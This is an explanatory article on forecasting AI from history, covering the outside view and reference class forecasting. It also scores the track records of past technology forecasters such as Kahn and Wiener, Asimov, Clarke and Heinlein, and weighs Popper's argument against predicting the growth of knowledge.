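# Forecasting AI from Historical Analogies

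## What does it mean to forecast AI from history?

Forecasting AI from history means using the record of earlier technologies, and of earlier attempts to predict them, as evidence about AI systems that do not exist yet. The forecasts are usually about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. No accepted theory of technological change predicts when AGI will arrive, so forecasters use historical evidence. Some use trend extrapolation, which assumes that a measured past rate of change will continue. Others use historical analogy, inferring that AI will follow the course of an earlier technology because the two share relevant features. For example, economists often class AI as a general-purpose technology and reason from how earlier ones, such as steam power and electricity, spread. A general-purpose technology is used across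 most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Forecasters can also gather a reference class, which is a set of past cases treated as similar to the one at hand, and find the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in that class.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace this kind of forecasting back to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction to a "Law of Acceleration" for all technology. He later extended the law to thought itself, and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini argue that disputes about AGI are still largely about how technological change works over the long run, not about the machines themselves. They go too far when they say the answers can't be scientifically proven, since a dated forecast can be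 checked once its date arrives, as Adams's now can. But they are right that even someone who thoroughly understands today's AI models needs some view of history to predict what will follow them.

One thought experiment is to ask what a well-informed person in 1500, 1750, 1900 or 1930 could have said about the world a century later, and then whether we are in the same position with AGI.

The business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton describes a popular variant of this experiment by the writer Tim Urban, in which George Washington travels from 1750 to the present and dies of the shock. Urban thinks Leonardo da Vinci would survive a trip from 1500 to 1750, and that a visitor would have to be a hunter-gatherer from before the Agricultural Revolution to die of the shock in 1750. Urban's version measures how much the world changed rather than how much anyone could have known in advance. These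 can differ, because people may predict a machine and still be astonished when they meet it, or fail to predict even a modest change.

The pictures of the year 2000 that Jean-Marc Côté and other artists drew between 1899 and 1910 are often cited, but they are weak evidence about foresight. The artists drew them for postcards and for cards that went into cigarette and cigar boxes, and were not trying to forecast as an engineer or an economist of 1900 might have. The World Economic Forum's *How good are we at predicting the future?* (2015) presents the 87 known pictures as a sign of how hard technology is to predict, and Mind Matters (2020) quotes a *Wired* article that finds virtually no hint in them of personal computers or the internet. More serious attempts have fared less badly. By the count of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, about 45 per cent of Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's hundred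 forecasts for the year 2000 came true.

There is now a stand-in for the informed person of 1930, a language model called talkie-1930-13b. It was trained on 260 billion tokens (words and word fragments) of English text from before 1930. In the sessions described in *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), participants questioned the model and then tried to predict its moral judgments, so the study tests whether people today can understand an older outlook. Whether such a model can also show what people in 1930 could have foreseen is a separate question.

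Anyone who runs the thought experiment already knows how things turned out, so they are prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more foreseeable once it is known. This bias makes it look as if people in 1900 had every clue they needed, which makes our own chances of forecasting AGI look better than they are. A collection of comically failed forecasts makes those chances look worse.

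### Possibility, timing and effects

"What could they have said?" combines three questions: whether a technology is possible, when it will arrive, and what it will do to society. A forecaster can answer one correctly and still get the others wrong. For example, one of the French cards shows an "aerocab" station. The artist was right that people would fly but wrong about how flying would fit into daily life.

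The same separation appears in two examples from *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) of problems for which the past offers little guidance. The first was the date by which medicine would find an effective cure for leukaemia. That question assumes a cure is possible and leaves only the timing open. The second was the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000. Reactors were already running in 1977, so whether and when they would arrive was settled, but people still could not say how much the world would use them.

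All three questions are still open for AGI, and people who seem to be on opposite sides are often answering different ones. Fisher and Severini present philosophers such as John Searle as tying intelligence to biology and so denying that AGI is possible. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge said in 1983 that he was more sure that machines would transform humanity than of how they would do it, and he thought the how was unimportant. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates AI's effects and deliberately looks only ten years ahead, so an argument against Searle that AGI is possible would not rebut his estimates.

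Forecasts of timing can also refer to different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that developed it), when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right. Language models wrote most of the report's prose under the researchers' direction.

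The definition of AGI matters for the same reason. OpenAI's charter uses "most economically valuable work" as the standard, while other definitions use the abilities of a well-educated adult or of the best human professional in each field. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Part of that 69-year gap is the time it takes to put a capability to work, and part seems to come only from the wording of the question. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, defines "transformative AI" as AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. A forecast of when transformative AI will arrive is therefore also a forecast of its effect on society, whether or not the forecaster has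 argued for that effect.

### The outside view

The idea that a forecaster should begin with other people's cases comes from research on errors in prediction. Kahneman and Tversky's *On the Psychology of Prediction, No. 4* describes experiments in which both naive and sophisticated subjects chose the outcome that best matched their impression of a case and paid little or no attention to how common that outcome was.

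In a 1977 report for the research agency of the US Defense Department, Kahneman and Tversky divided what a forecaster knows into singular information, about the case itself, and distributional information, about how similar cases came out. For a new novel, the author, style and plot are singular information, and the sales figures of novels in general are distributional. People rely on singular information even when they have little of it. Kahneman and Tversky called this the "internal approach" and recommended using an "external approach" alongside it. The terms "inside view" and "outside view" came later, as Kahneman recalls in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. An inside view is a forecast made from a model of how the particular case works, and an outside view is a forecast made from the record of similar cases, without modelling the details of the particular case.

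Ignoring the details of a project can improve a forecast because a plan describes only the course of events in which nothing goes wrong. A builder finishes on time only if there is no strike, late delivery or freak weather. Each of these is unlikely, but ten independent mishaps with a 5 per cent chance apiece leave a 40 per cent chance that at least one occurs. People are bad at combining such risks by intuition. A forecast based on how long similar buildings took already accounts for them, including mishaps that nobody thought to list.

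The standard illustration comes from *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993), in a passage reprinted in the forum post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*. In 1976 Kahneman was on a team writing a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making in Israel. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long the team still needed to complete a draft. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked one member, an expert in curriculum development, to recall other teams at the same stage. The expert said that about 40 per cent of them had given up, and that he could think of none among the rest that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He thought this team was, if anything, slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished about eight years later.

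The expert already knew the statistics when he and the others gave their estimates, but nobody, including him, treated them as relevant, and no estimate exceeded 30 months. Still, this is one story, told by a participant who knew the ending, and the reference class came from one person's memory. It illustrates the method but can't show how often it produces better forecasts.

### A small worked example

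Suppose a museum wants to put its catalogue online. The staff allow four months for photography, five for writing the entries, two for building the site and one for checking. Their inside-view forecast is the sum, twelve months.

Now they call ten museums that have tried the same thing. Two gave up. The other eight all took more than twelve months (14, 16, 18, 20, 21, 24, 30 and 41), with an average of 23. The outside view is therefore that they have a one-in-five chance of never finishing, and that if they do finish, it will take about 23 months.

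The staff do know things about their own museum, and Kahneman and Tversky offer a rule for using them without being carried away:

corrected estimate = class average + *r* × (own estimate − class average)

Here *r* is the correlation between forecasts and what actually happened, from 0 for worthless forecasts to 1 for perfect ones. Where there are no records, Kahneman and Tversky suggest asking how often the forecaster could tell which of two projects would take longer, then doubling that proportion and subtracting one. If the staff would be right 70 per cent of the time, *r* is roughly 0.4 and the corrected estimate is 23 + 0.4 × (12 − 23), or 18.6 months. Under standard statistical assumptions, the width of the range of likely outcomes is multiplied by √(1 − *r*²), which is 0.92 when *r* is 0.4. Many of Kahneman and Tversky's students found it hard to accept that a forecaster with real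 knowledge of the case gains only 8 per cent in precision.

When they proposed the procedure, they acknowledged that nobody had tested it systematically. Planners adopted it anyway. According to *From Nobel Prize to project management*, the American Planning Association encouraged its use in 2005, under the name reference class forecasting, in addition to traditional methods for non-routine projects.

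### When the project is AGI

An inside view is still possible for AGI, to a degree. The best-known example is a 2020 model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which projects when available computing power will match an anchor, typically an estimate of the human brain's capacity. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* classes it as an inside view because it rests on an explicit model of how AI may develop. But an inside view can include extrapolation from past trends, and this one uses it to forecast computing power.

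The outside view is harder to apply to AGI. Forecasters don't agree that any AGI project has been completed, so they have no list of durations to average. They also can't estimate *r* because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, the field has no resolved AGI forecasts against which to check anyone's accuracy. As the competing definitions show, forecasters even disagree about what would count as finishing.

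Kahneman and Tversky called such problems "essentially unique" and conceded that experts have only singular information to go on when forecasting them. Their partial remedy was to change the question until it had a reference class. For example, even if development projects in different technologies can't be compared by cost, they may be comparable by how far they went over budget. In 2021, Tom Davidson, who was then also working on AI forecasts at Open Philanthropy, did something similar for AGI. He built an outside view from several reference classes and used Bayesian reasoning, starting with a probability and revising it as evidence came in.

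Any reference class for AGI consists of things other than AGI, so its base rate applies only if AGI resembles them closely enough. The museum staff barely had to defend their comparison. A forecaster who compares AGI to past inventions, or to past ambitions of science, is relying on a historical analogy from the first step, and people disagree sharply about which one to choose. It is also easy to pick a class that contains only successes by accident. Kahneman's colleague was asked about all the teams he could recall, so he remembered the 40 per cent that gave up, whereas a list of great inventions leaves out the failures.

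Even forecasters who consider AI unprecedented may need to start from a historical case. Sarma and colleagues call AGI unprecedented and historical analogies "of limited value". Yet when they need to say how long deployment might lag behind capability, they turn to the electrification of American factories, and then list reasons why AI might spread faster. They seem to have had little alternative, since reasons to expect a difference only make sense if there is an earlier case to compare with.

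Missing historical cases matter more for some questions than for others. A single precedent may be enough to show that AI is possible, and the human brain is a fair candidate unless Searle is right about biology. Forecasting when AI will arrive requires knowing how much durations varied across many past cases. Forecasting its effects also requires knowing which features of the earlier technology produced its effects, and whether AI has those features.

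In every case, forecasters should expect to be overconfident. If people are 98 per cent certain that a range contains the true value of some quantity, the value should fall outside it 2 per cent of the time. Kahneman and Tversky cite studies in which it typically fell outside more than 25 per cent of the time. They note an exception, weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature, and attribute it to repetition and prompt feedback. Forecasters of AGI have neither, and Kahneman and Tversky warn that simply telling people to widen their ranges does little good.

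## How often were past forecasts of technology right?

Several people have counted how many old technology forecasts came true. Most found that between a third and a half did, and a few found that three quarters or more did. Averaging these figures makes little sense, because the scorers chose very different forecasters and some judged far more generously than others.

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, examined Americans' predictions from that period about new technologies and their effects. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to coming true. This is a lenient test, since it counts developments still in progress as successes, and even the latest predictions had had 36 years to come true. Accuracy was at best weakly related to forecasters' general technical knowledge and unrelated to their expertise in the field concerned. People who expected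 things to stay the same were about as accurate as people who expected change. Predictions of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself.

Military forecasters seem to have done much better. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* assesses forecasts for 2020 covering guns, missiles, unmanned systems and electronic warfare. Experts graded the accuracy of each forecast, and the average grade was 0.76. A set of forecasts that were each three-quarters right would score about the same, so the average doesn't show how many came completely true. Armed forces also fund the development of weapons they expect to need, which can help their forecasts come true.

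The highest figure is for H. G. Wells. Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* summarises an article by Paul Crabtree, who judged about 80 per cent of the dozens of predictions in Wells's *Anticipations* (1901) to be at least partly right. Partly right is an easy standard to meet. Wells is also a natural choice for anyone writing about remarkable forecasts, so his record can't show how well forecasters usually do.

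### The year 2000, as seen from 1967

The best-documented case is *The Year 2000*, a book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener with a hit rate of about 45 per cent. The book drew on five years of work at the Hudson Institute, a research organisation Kahn had co-founded. It lists a hundred technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener considered very likely by the end of the twentieth century.

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports how eight experts judged that list. According to Muehlhauser's (2017) review for Open Philanthropy, the judges worked independently and used a five-point scale. A 1 meant a truly remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good prediction that had come true, a 3 something that might still happen, and a 4 a plain mistake. A 5 meant that the judge wondered what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. A forecast counted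 as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. This rule was strict enough that a forecast rated 2 by seven judges and 3 by the eighth would fail, with an average of 2.125.

The four best-rated forecasts included the pervasive use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and cheap high-capacity communication, perhaps through "light pipes". The four lowest-rated were human hibernation for hours or days, human hibernation for months or years, nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and cheap ground-based defence against ballistic missiles.

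Kahn and Wiener's success in computing extended beyond a few famous examples. Albright sorted their hundred forecasts into nine fields and found that about 80 per cent of those in computers and communication were correct. Since the overall figure was 45 per cent, the other fields together must have done worse than that. A reader in 1967 who trusted Kahn and Wiener only on computers would have been well informed, but would have needed a reason to choose computers over, say, undersea mining or medicine.

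Muehlhauser also argues that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. They wrote that one could find a responsible opinion arguing for the "great likelihood" of each of their hundred innovations, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of these estimates. That could mean they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred to happen, or only that they thought most of them fairly likely. To decide which they meant, Muehlhauser uses the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" possibilities. Kahn and Wiener described these as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between about 17 and 83 per cent. If everything on the first list was more likely than everything on the second, each of the hundred had a probability above 83 per cent.

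This argument relies heavily on one vague phrase, and Kahn and Wiener may only have meant that the first list was more likely on the whole. But even on the milder reading, where "great likelihood" means about 65 to 90 per cent, they expected considerably more than 45 successes.

The Brier score can show how much such overconfidence reduces accuracy. It is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave each event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If Kahn and Wiener gave each of their hundred innovations a 90 per cent chance and 45 occurred, their score is 0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45. A forecaster who knew nothing and gave each one a 50 per cent chance would have scored 0.25.

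### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Any study of famous forecasters risks picking people who are famous because they guessed well. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, tried to avoid this in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* by choosing people known for something else. He vaguely remembered that science fiction had a "Big Three", searched for the phrase, and chose the writers who came up, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He then had the research group Arb score the forecasts in their non-fiction.

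In about eight weeks, the group collected 475 files of books, essays and interviews, covering roughly a third of the three men's non-fiction, and extracted every prediction it could find related to technology. Contractors helped mark each one as right, wrong, or ambiguous or a near miss. The scorers also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) through 3 (speculative but on trend) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Most of the predictions had no clear date, so the scorers usually assigned them the average time horizon of that author's dated predictions. Karnofsky excluded predictions with horizons of less than 30 years.

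He reports the following counts. The second percentage column is calculated from them, with the ambiguous cases and near misses treated as failures.

| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, of those marked right or wrong | Right, of all | Right on difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 14 of 24 |
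| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 1 of 17 |

Some successes are striking. In 1964, Asimov expected that by 2014 people would use their phone screens to study documents and read passages from books. He also expected that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would be planning a manned expedition. But also in 1964, he predicted vehicles that travelled a foot or two above the ground. Clarke foresaw in 1964 that satellites would let people reach friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where those friends were, yet in 1949 he had predicted robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983. Heinlein's successes were often safe predictions, such as that nobody would invent time travel. He predicted both that the common cold would still lack a cure and that medicine would conquer it.

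Karnofsky also discusses two assessments of predictions that the inventor Ray Kurzweil published in 1999 for 2009 and 2019. About as many of the 2009 predictions were true or weakly true as were false or weakly false. Among the 2019 predictions, those that were false or weakly false outnumbered those that were true or weakly true by almost three to one.

| Scored by | Forecasts | Horizon | What counted as success | Result |
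|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | By Americans, 1890–1940 | Checked by 1976 | Fulfilled or in the process of fulfilment | Under half |
| Albright | 100 innovations from *The Year 2000* | 33 years | Average rating of 2 or lower from eight judges | About 45% |
| *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* | Military technologies | 20–30 years | Experts' grades, averaged | 0.76 |
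| Wilson Quarterly, citing Crabtree | Dozens by Wells, 1901 | Checked in 2007 | At least partly right | About 80% |
| Arb, for Karnofsky | 389 by three novelists, ambiguous ones left out | 30 years or more | Marked right | 44% |

### Fine or poor?

Karnofsky calls this record "fine", meaning that the three writers did about as well as you would expect of a reasonably thoughtful person trying something at random. He says he has no numerical standard for "fine" and just read the predictions and judged how hard they seemed. He is impressed that Asimov got nearly half of his specific, non-obvious predictions right 50 years ahead. He thinks past forecasters often got 40 to 50 per cent of their interesting predictions right, but looked foolish because they had presented all of them as near certainties.

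His standard is low because he is answering people who say that nobody can say anything useful about the distant future, and that forecasts of advanced AI therefore deserve no attention. A hit rate of 40 per cent on hard questions is enough to answer them, though it would not justify staking a fortune on one particular forecast.

Not everyone accepts this reading of the record. Jonny Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* points to Dan Luu, who has analysed futurists' predictions himself and responded to several of the other analyses. The first argument for calling the record poor is that near misses are still misses, and leaving them out raises the hit rate. Asimov's predictions about pure technology are 73 per cent right if the eight ambiguous ones are excluded, but 48 per cent (11 of 23) if they count as misses. The fair figure is probably in between, since some of the eight were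 impossible to judge.

A second complaint is that many of the predictions are too vague or too safe to deserve credit. Arb's file on Clarke has many examples. The scorers marked his 1986 statement that "we should start worrying about a higher level of values" for military robots as right, but noted that it was almost too vague to mean anything. They gave only partial credit to his claim that television would remain the greatest source of lowest-common-denominator programming, because they found it essentially unfalsifiable. They gave full credit to his prediction that nearly every American home would have a video player, though they rated it as expert consensus at the time.

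The measured success rate also depends on how scorers divide a text into predictions. In one sentence, Clarke listed the jobs that the descendants of factory robots would hold by 2019. Arb split that sentence into at least five predictions, and marked undersea explorers, construction workers, nuclear plant inspectors and crime fighters as right and "cybernetic companions" as wrong. The evidence for the crime fighters includes the police robot that killed a suspect in Dallas with explosives in 2016. A scorer who treated the sentence as one prediction, that robots would move into more skilled work, would have recorded one success instead of four. Splitting can also add failures, because five wrong details in a sentence count as five failures even if they all come from the same mistaken idea.

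Spicer gives some idea of how much scores depend on the scorer. He had a language model extract and mark the predictions in a single newspaper article by Asimov, using broadly the same rubric as the original scorers. Ten of the model's predictions matched theirs, and seven of those ten received the same mark. Before he adjusted his instructions, the model had generally been harsher. One model he tried found between 6 and 17 predictions in the article, depending on the run. This was a quick trial on one text, and language models make their own mistakes, but people face the same problem in deciding what Asimov was committing himself to.

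Strict and generous scorers also disagree about bold forecasts. Karnofsky forgives Kurzweil a low hit rate because his predictions were daring, and puts his record between "mediocre" and "fine". Such leniency seems fair only if some of the daring predictions come true, and not just the safe ones. Kurzweil was right that cochlear implants would be in wide use by 2019, but that required only the continuation of a slow, steady rise. His 2001 forecast that within a decade life expectancy would be growing by more than a year every year was daring, and it failed.

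Another weakness of the assessment of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 is that it gives more weight to predictions that attracted more votes. Its percentages are shares of all votes cast, and volunteers chose which predictions to rate. The record is much worse than "mediocre" if you average the votes on each prediction and round the result. Only 3 of the 105 predictions then come out as true, 32 are plainly false, and the rest fall in between.

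The choice of forecasters probably matters as much as how their predictions are marked. Kurzweil built his reputation on predicting the future, which gives him a strong incentive to make exciting predictions. Asimov and Clarke made predictions on the side, but they may be a less neutral sample than Karnofsky hoped. Readers could well be more likely to keep a science-fiction writer in print if his imagined future has aged well, in which case the "Big Three" were partly selected for foresight. Asimov also wrote a lot of popular science and had certainly thought about the future far more than most people.

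Karnofsky also argues that today's AI forecasters deserve more trust than the novelists because they work much harder at it. They conduct surveys, write long reports, train themselves to judge their own uncertainty and state probabilities. They may deserve more trust, but the older record gives little support to the idea that hard work produces much better long-range forecasts. Kahn and Wiener drew on five years of an institute's work and got about 45 per cent right, while the three novelists, mostly guessing off the cuff, got 44 per cent. The comparison is rough because the two lists may have differed in difficulty.

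### Did Heinlein predict space travel?

In 1949, Heinlein wrote, "Space travel we will have, not fifty years from now, but much sooner." The scorers marked this prediction as wrong, even though the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and sent a man into orbit in 1961, and the United States landed two men on the Moon in 1969.

Just before Heinlein's line about space travel, a married couple discuss an elderly aunt who has gone to live on the Moon and wants them to visit. The wife does not want to sit in an air-conditioned cave, and her husband tells her she will like it when she is as old and frail as Aunt Jane. In that context, "space travel" seems to mean ordinary people going to the Moon, which did not happen within fifty years and still hasn't. A reader who sees only that line will think Heinlein was right and well ahead of his time.

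Both readings are reasonable, and more context doesn't always settle such disputes. Heinlein also wrote that interplanetary travel was waiting at the front door, cash on delivery, and "yours when you pay for it". This could mean that tickets would be cheap and ordinary, or equally that the technology was within reach and only the money was missing. In 1965 he commented that "we" were now paying and that the cost was high, which suggests he was happy to count government programmes. But if he meant people travelling to other planets, nobody has done so yet, despite heavy government spending since then.

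The scorers were too generous with a third prediction, Heinlein's claim that an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across the continent. They first marked it as right, apparently because autopilots exist, and later agreed to change it to ambiguous. Heinlein wrote in 1980 that such a system ought to be built, so he evidently didn't think it existed yet.

The same disagreement extends to Heinlein's whole list of predictions for the year 2000. Justin Rye went through the list in 1997 and found the predictions laughably inaccurate. The novelist John C. Wright graded the same list in reply, in *Robert Heinlein's famous predictions*, and found the predictions "both bold and accurate".

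Changing the verdict on one prediction has little effect on an overall score. If the scorers had accepted the line about space travel, Heinlein's hit rate would have risen from 32 to 33 per cent. The effect is much larger in the small categories that might seem most relevant to AI. Asimov got five of his six difficult, dated predictions about pure technology right, or 83 per cent, and changing one of those five to wrong would lower his rate to 67 per cent.

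### What is a hit rate of 45 per cent worth?

Even if everyone agreed on which forecasts were right, a hit rate would not show how much a forecaster knew, because it also depends on how easy the forecasts were. Suppose two people each list twenty inventions and each gets nine right. If informed people at the time would have given each invention on the first list a 10% chance, they would have expected two successes, so the first forecaster knew something they did not. If they would have given each invention on the second list a 60% chance, they would have expected twelve, so the second forecaster did worse than conventional wisdom.

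Muehlhauser says it is hard to tell how good Kahn and Wiener's results are, for three reasons. First, nobody polled experts in 1967 about their hundred innovations, so there is no baseline of expert opinion to compare them with. Second, many of the forecasts were ambiguous. The judges largely agreed about satellite broadcasts to homes but differed widely over "new techniques for keeping physically fit". Third, the book leaves some doubt about how far Kahn and Wiener were trying to forecast at all, rather than explore possibilities.

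Karnofsky reports that he and Muehlhauser searched widely for systematic evidence and found little, mainly because futurists' track records are so hard to judge. He mentions one paper that reports an overall accuracy of 37 per cent, but says the figure is hard to interpret without a sense of how difficult the predictions were.

Difficulty ratings are meant to fill this gap, but the people who assign them already know what happened. Hindsight bias should make successful predictions look easier than they were. But the top grade on the scale is "prescient", an awkward label for a forecast that turned out to be wrong, and this should make successful predictions look harder. It is hard to say which effect is stronger. Clarke was right on 58 per cent of his difficult predictions but 47 per cent of his predictions overall. He may have been better at hard questions than at easy ones, or the ratings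 may not measure difficulty very well. With only 24 difficult predictions, the difference could also be chance.

Hit rates also leave out what forecasters failed to mention. One commenter on *Futurism's Track Record*, an earlier post of Muehlhauser's impressions, thinks missing home computers, the web and antibiotics was worse than predicting too much. Another replies that Murray Leinster described networked home computers and something like a search engine in a 1946 story. A third points out that there was so much pulp science fiction that one could find a match for almost any invention. This last objection seems right to me about single stories, because a reader in 1946 had no way of knowing which ones to believe.

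The record is too weak to show how skilled long-range forecasters are. It does rule out the strongest pessimism about forecasting, because Asimov's prediction of a phone with a readable screen and Kahn and Wiener's 80 per cent success rate on computers and communication are hard to attribute to luck. But it doesn't support being 90 per cent sure of a long list of inventions.

### Which patterns recur?

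Forecast accuracy clearly depends on the field of technology. Besides Albright's result for computers and communication, *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* reports large and statistically significant differences in accuracy between technologies for acquiring and processing information and technologies meant to have physical effects. But computing is not always easy to forecast. Kurzweil wrongly predicted in 2005 that by the end of the decade computers would disappear as distinct objects, with displays built into people's glasses. Kahn and Wiener may have done well on computers because progress there was about to be unusually fast, which favors forecasters who predict a lot of progress.

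The evidence that forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they look is less consistent. Kurzweil did much worse at 20 years than at 10, although his 20-year predictions may also have been bolder. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' political forecasts fell towards chance about five years ahead. Yet the military forecasters looked 20 to 30 years ahead and apparently did better than Kurzweil did at 10. Accuracy may fall less with time when a forecast is that an established kind of technology will keep improving than when it depends on a particular political crisis.

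It is similarly hard to show that expertise helps. Wise found almost no benefit. Microsoft's internal memos from the 1990s are a possible counterexample. In them, Bill Gates and his colleagues, who understood the technology in detail, saw that the web browser could become a platform in its own right and threaten Windows. But people remember the memos because they were right, so they are weaker evidence than a sample chosen in advance. Steve Ballmer, with access to equally good information, later said there was "no chance" of the iPhone winning a significant market share.

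Muehlhauser's impression in *Futurism's Track Record* is that the educated elite of any period almost always massively underestimates what will be technically possible, while futurists are much better at this but often expect things too soon. He had read many old predictions but had not scored a sample. Kurzweil's results and Clarke's robots on Mars fit the claim that futurists expect things too soon. Clarke's 1986 prediction for 2019 that computers able to program computers would force thousands of programmers to retrain may also fit. Arb correctly marked it as wrong for 2019, but it looks much more reasonable now that language models write software. Even if the educated elite does underestimate what is possible, it would be a mistake to side with whoever expects more, because Wise found that predictions of change were no more accurate than predictions that things would stay the same.

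Muehlhauser also thinks that futurists, like everyone else, show little ability to predict a technology's long-term social consequences or which working prototypes will make commercial sense. The scored evidence, including Wise's result for 1890 to 1940, supports him. In Karnofsky's counts, Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein were all right more often about what technology could do than about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Asimov was right on 73 per cent of the first kind of prediction and 32 per cent of the second, Clarke on 51 and 40 per cent, and Heinlein on 41 and 19 per cent.

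## What could people know in advance about a later era's technology?

The philosopher Karl Popper thought he could prove that nobody can foresee the course of history, because nobody can foresee what people will discover. If he was right, forecasters like Asimov succeeded either by luck or because they were predicting things that were hardly new. His argument appears in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, a book against theories that claim to have found laws of historical development. *Can we predict the future course of history?* reproduces his outline of the proof, which begins with three steps:

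1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of human history.

Popper concluded that no scientific theory of history could serve as a basis for prediction. His argument depends mostly on the claim that people can't scientifically predict how their knowledge will grow, because they can't know today what they will only know tomorrow. If a physicist in 1957 had fully described a discovery of 1980 and had good grounds for believing it, the discovery would have been made in 1957. Popper admitted that this was not a logical proof, but said he had constructed one elsewhere, showing that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

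In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrates the point with an example he credits to Popper. A man in the Old Stone Age predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is. The man struggles to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realises that nobody else will invent the wheel, because he has just done so.

### What Popper and MacIntyre rule out

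MacIntyre's conclusion applies only to "radically new" concepts. He doesn't count the flying machine as one, because anyone who knows what birds and machines are can combine the two ideas. By the same test, a thinking machine is not radically new, so his argument doesn't rule out predicting AGI, though it may well imply that people could not have predicted the methods AI researchers now use.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that nobody has yet, then nobody has it now, but this doesn't show that there will be any such knowledge. The objection is sound, but the article also accepts that earlier generations failed to anticipate an enormous amount and that ours probably has too. Popper's second step is therefore still a good generalisation about the past, though it can have exceptions.

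The most important exception for technology is that people can know that a problem has a solution without knowing the solution, as mathematicians routinely do. Euclid proved that there is always a larger prime number, but his proof doesn't identify the next one. Mises Wire points out that some people in the early twentieth century predicted television without understanding how to make a television set. The Stone Age forecaster couldn't predict the wheel without inventing it, because a wheel is so simple that describing it amounts to designing it. But he could safely have predicted that someone would find an easier way to move heavy loads.

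MacIntyre seems to overlook this when he discusses computers. He argues that nobody could have predicted the theorem Alan Turing proved in the 1930s, or therefore the later work on computers that depended on it. He makes an exception, in brackets, for Charles Babbage. But Babbage had designed a programmable, general-purpose calculating machine in the 1830s, and in 1843 Ada Lovelace suggested that such a machine might compose music. They knew a good deal about what computers could do a century before Turing's theorem.

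MacIntyre also argues from a result by the logician Alonzo Church, who showed that no mechanical procedure can determine, for every formula in a rich enough branch of mathematics, whether it has a proof. MacIntyre infers that no computer program could predict which unproved formulas mathematicians will prove in the next ten years. This doesn't follow, because Church's result rules out a procedure that is right about every formula, and MacIntyre's program would only have to identify some of them.

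### Feasibility from physical law

One way to show that something is possible before anyone can build it is to calculate. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an analysis of space travel by rocket, based on this equation:

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(mass at launch ÷ mass when the fuel runs out)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Getting into orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including what the rocket loses to gravity and air resistance. A gunpowder rocket with an exhaust speed of 1 kilometre per second would have to weigh about 12,000 times as much at launch as when its fuel ran out, which is impractical. Tsiolkovsky proposed burning liquid hydrogen in liquid oxygen, which gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second and lowers the ratio to about 8.5. That is hard to achieve but not absurd. The first liquid-fuelled rocket flew in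 1926, and the first satellite reached orbit in 1957.

Eric Drexler, an American engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, calls this kind of study exploratory engineering. The engineer chooses a machine that nobody can yet make and analyses it using only established physics, leaving wide margins wherever the calculations are uncertain. The design doesn't have to be efficient or affordable, because the aim is only to show that later engineers could do at least this much. Popper's argument doesn't apply, since the analysis uses no future knowledge. New discoveries may lead to a better design, but they are unlikely to make the old one impossible.

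In 1945, for example, Arthur C. Clarke proposed using satellites for communications. He calculated that a satellite about 36,000 kilometres up would circle the Earth once a day and so stay above the same spot on the equator, and that three of them could relay broadcasts to nearly the whole world. He was right about this, but he expected people to live on board, because engineers had not yet invented the transistor and radio equipment needed someone to replace its valves.

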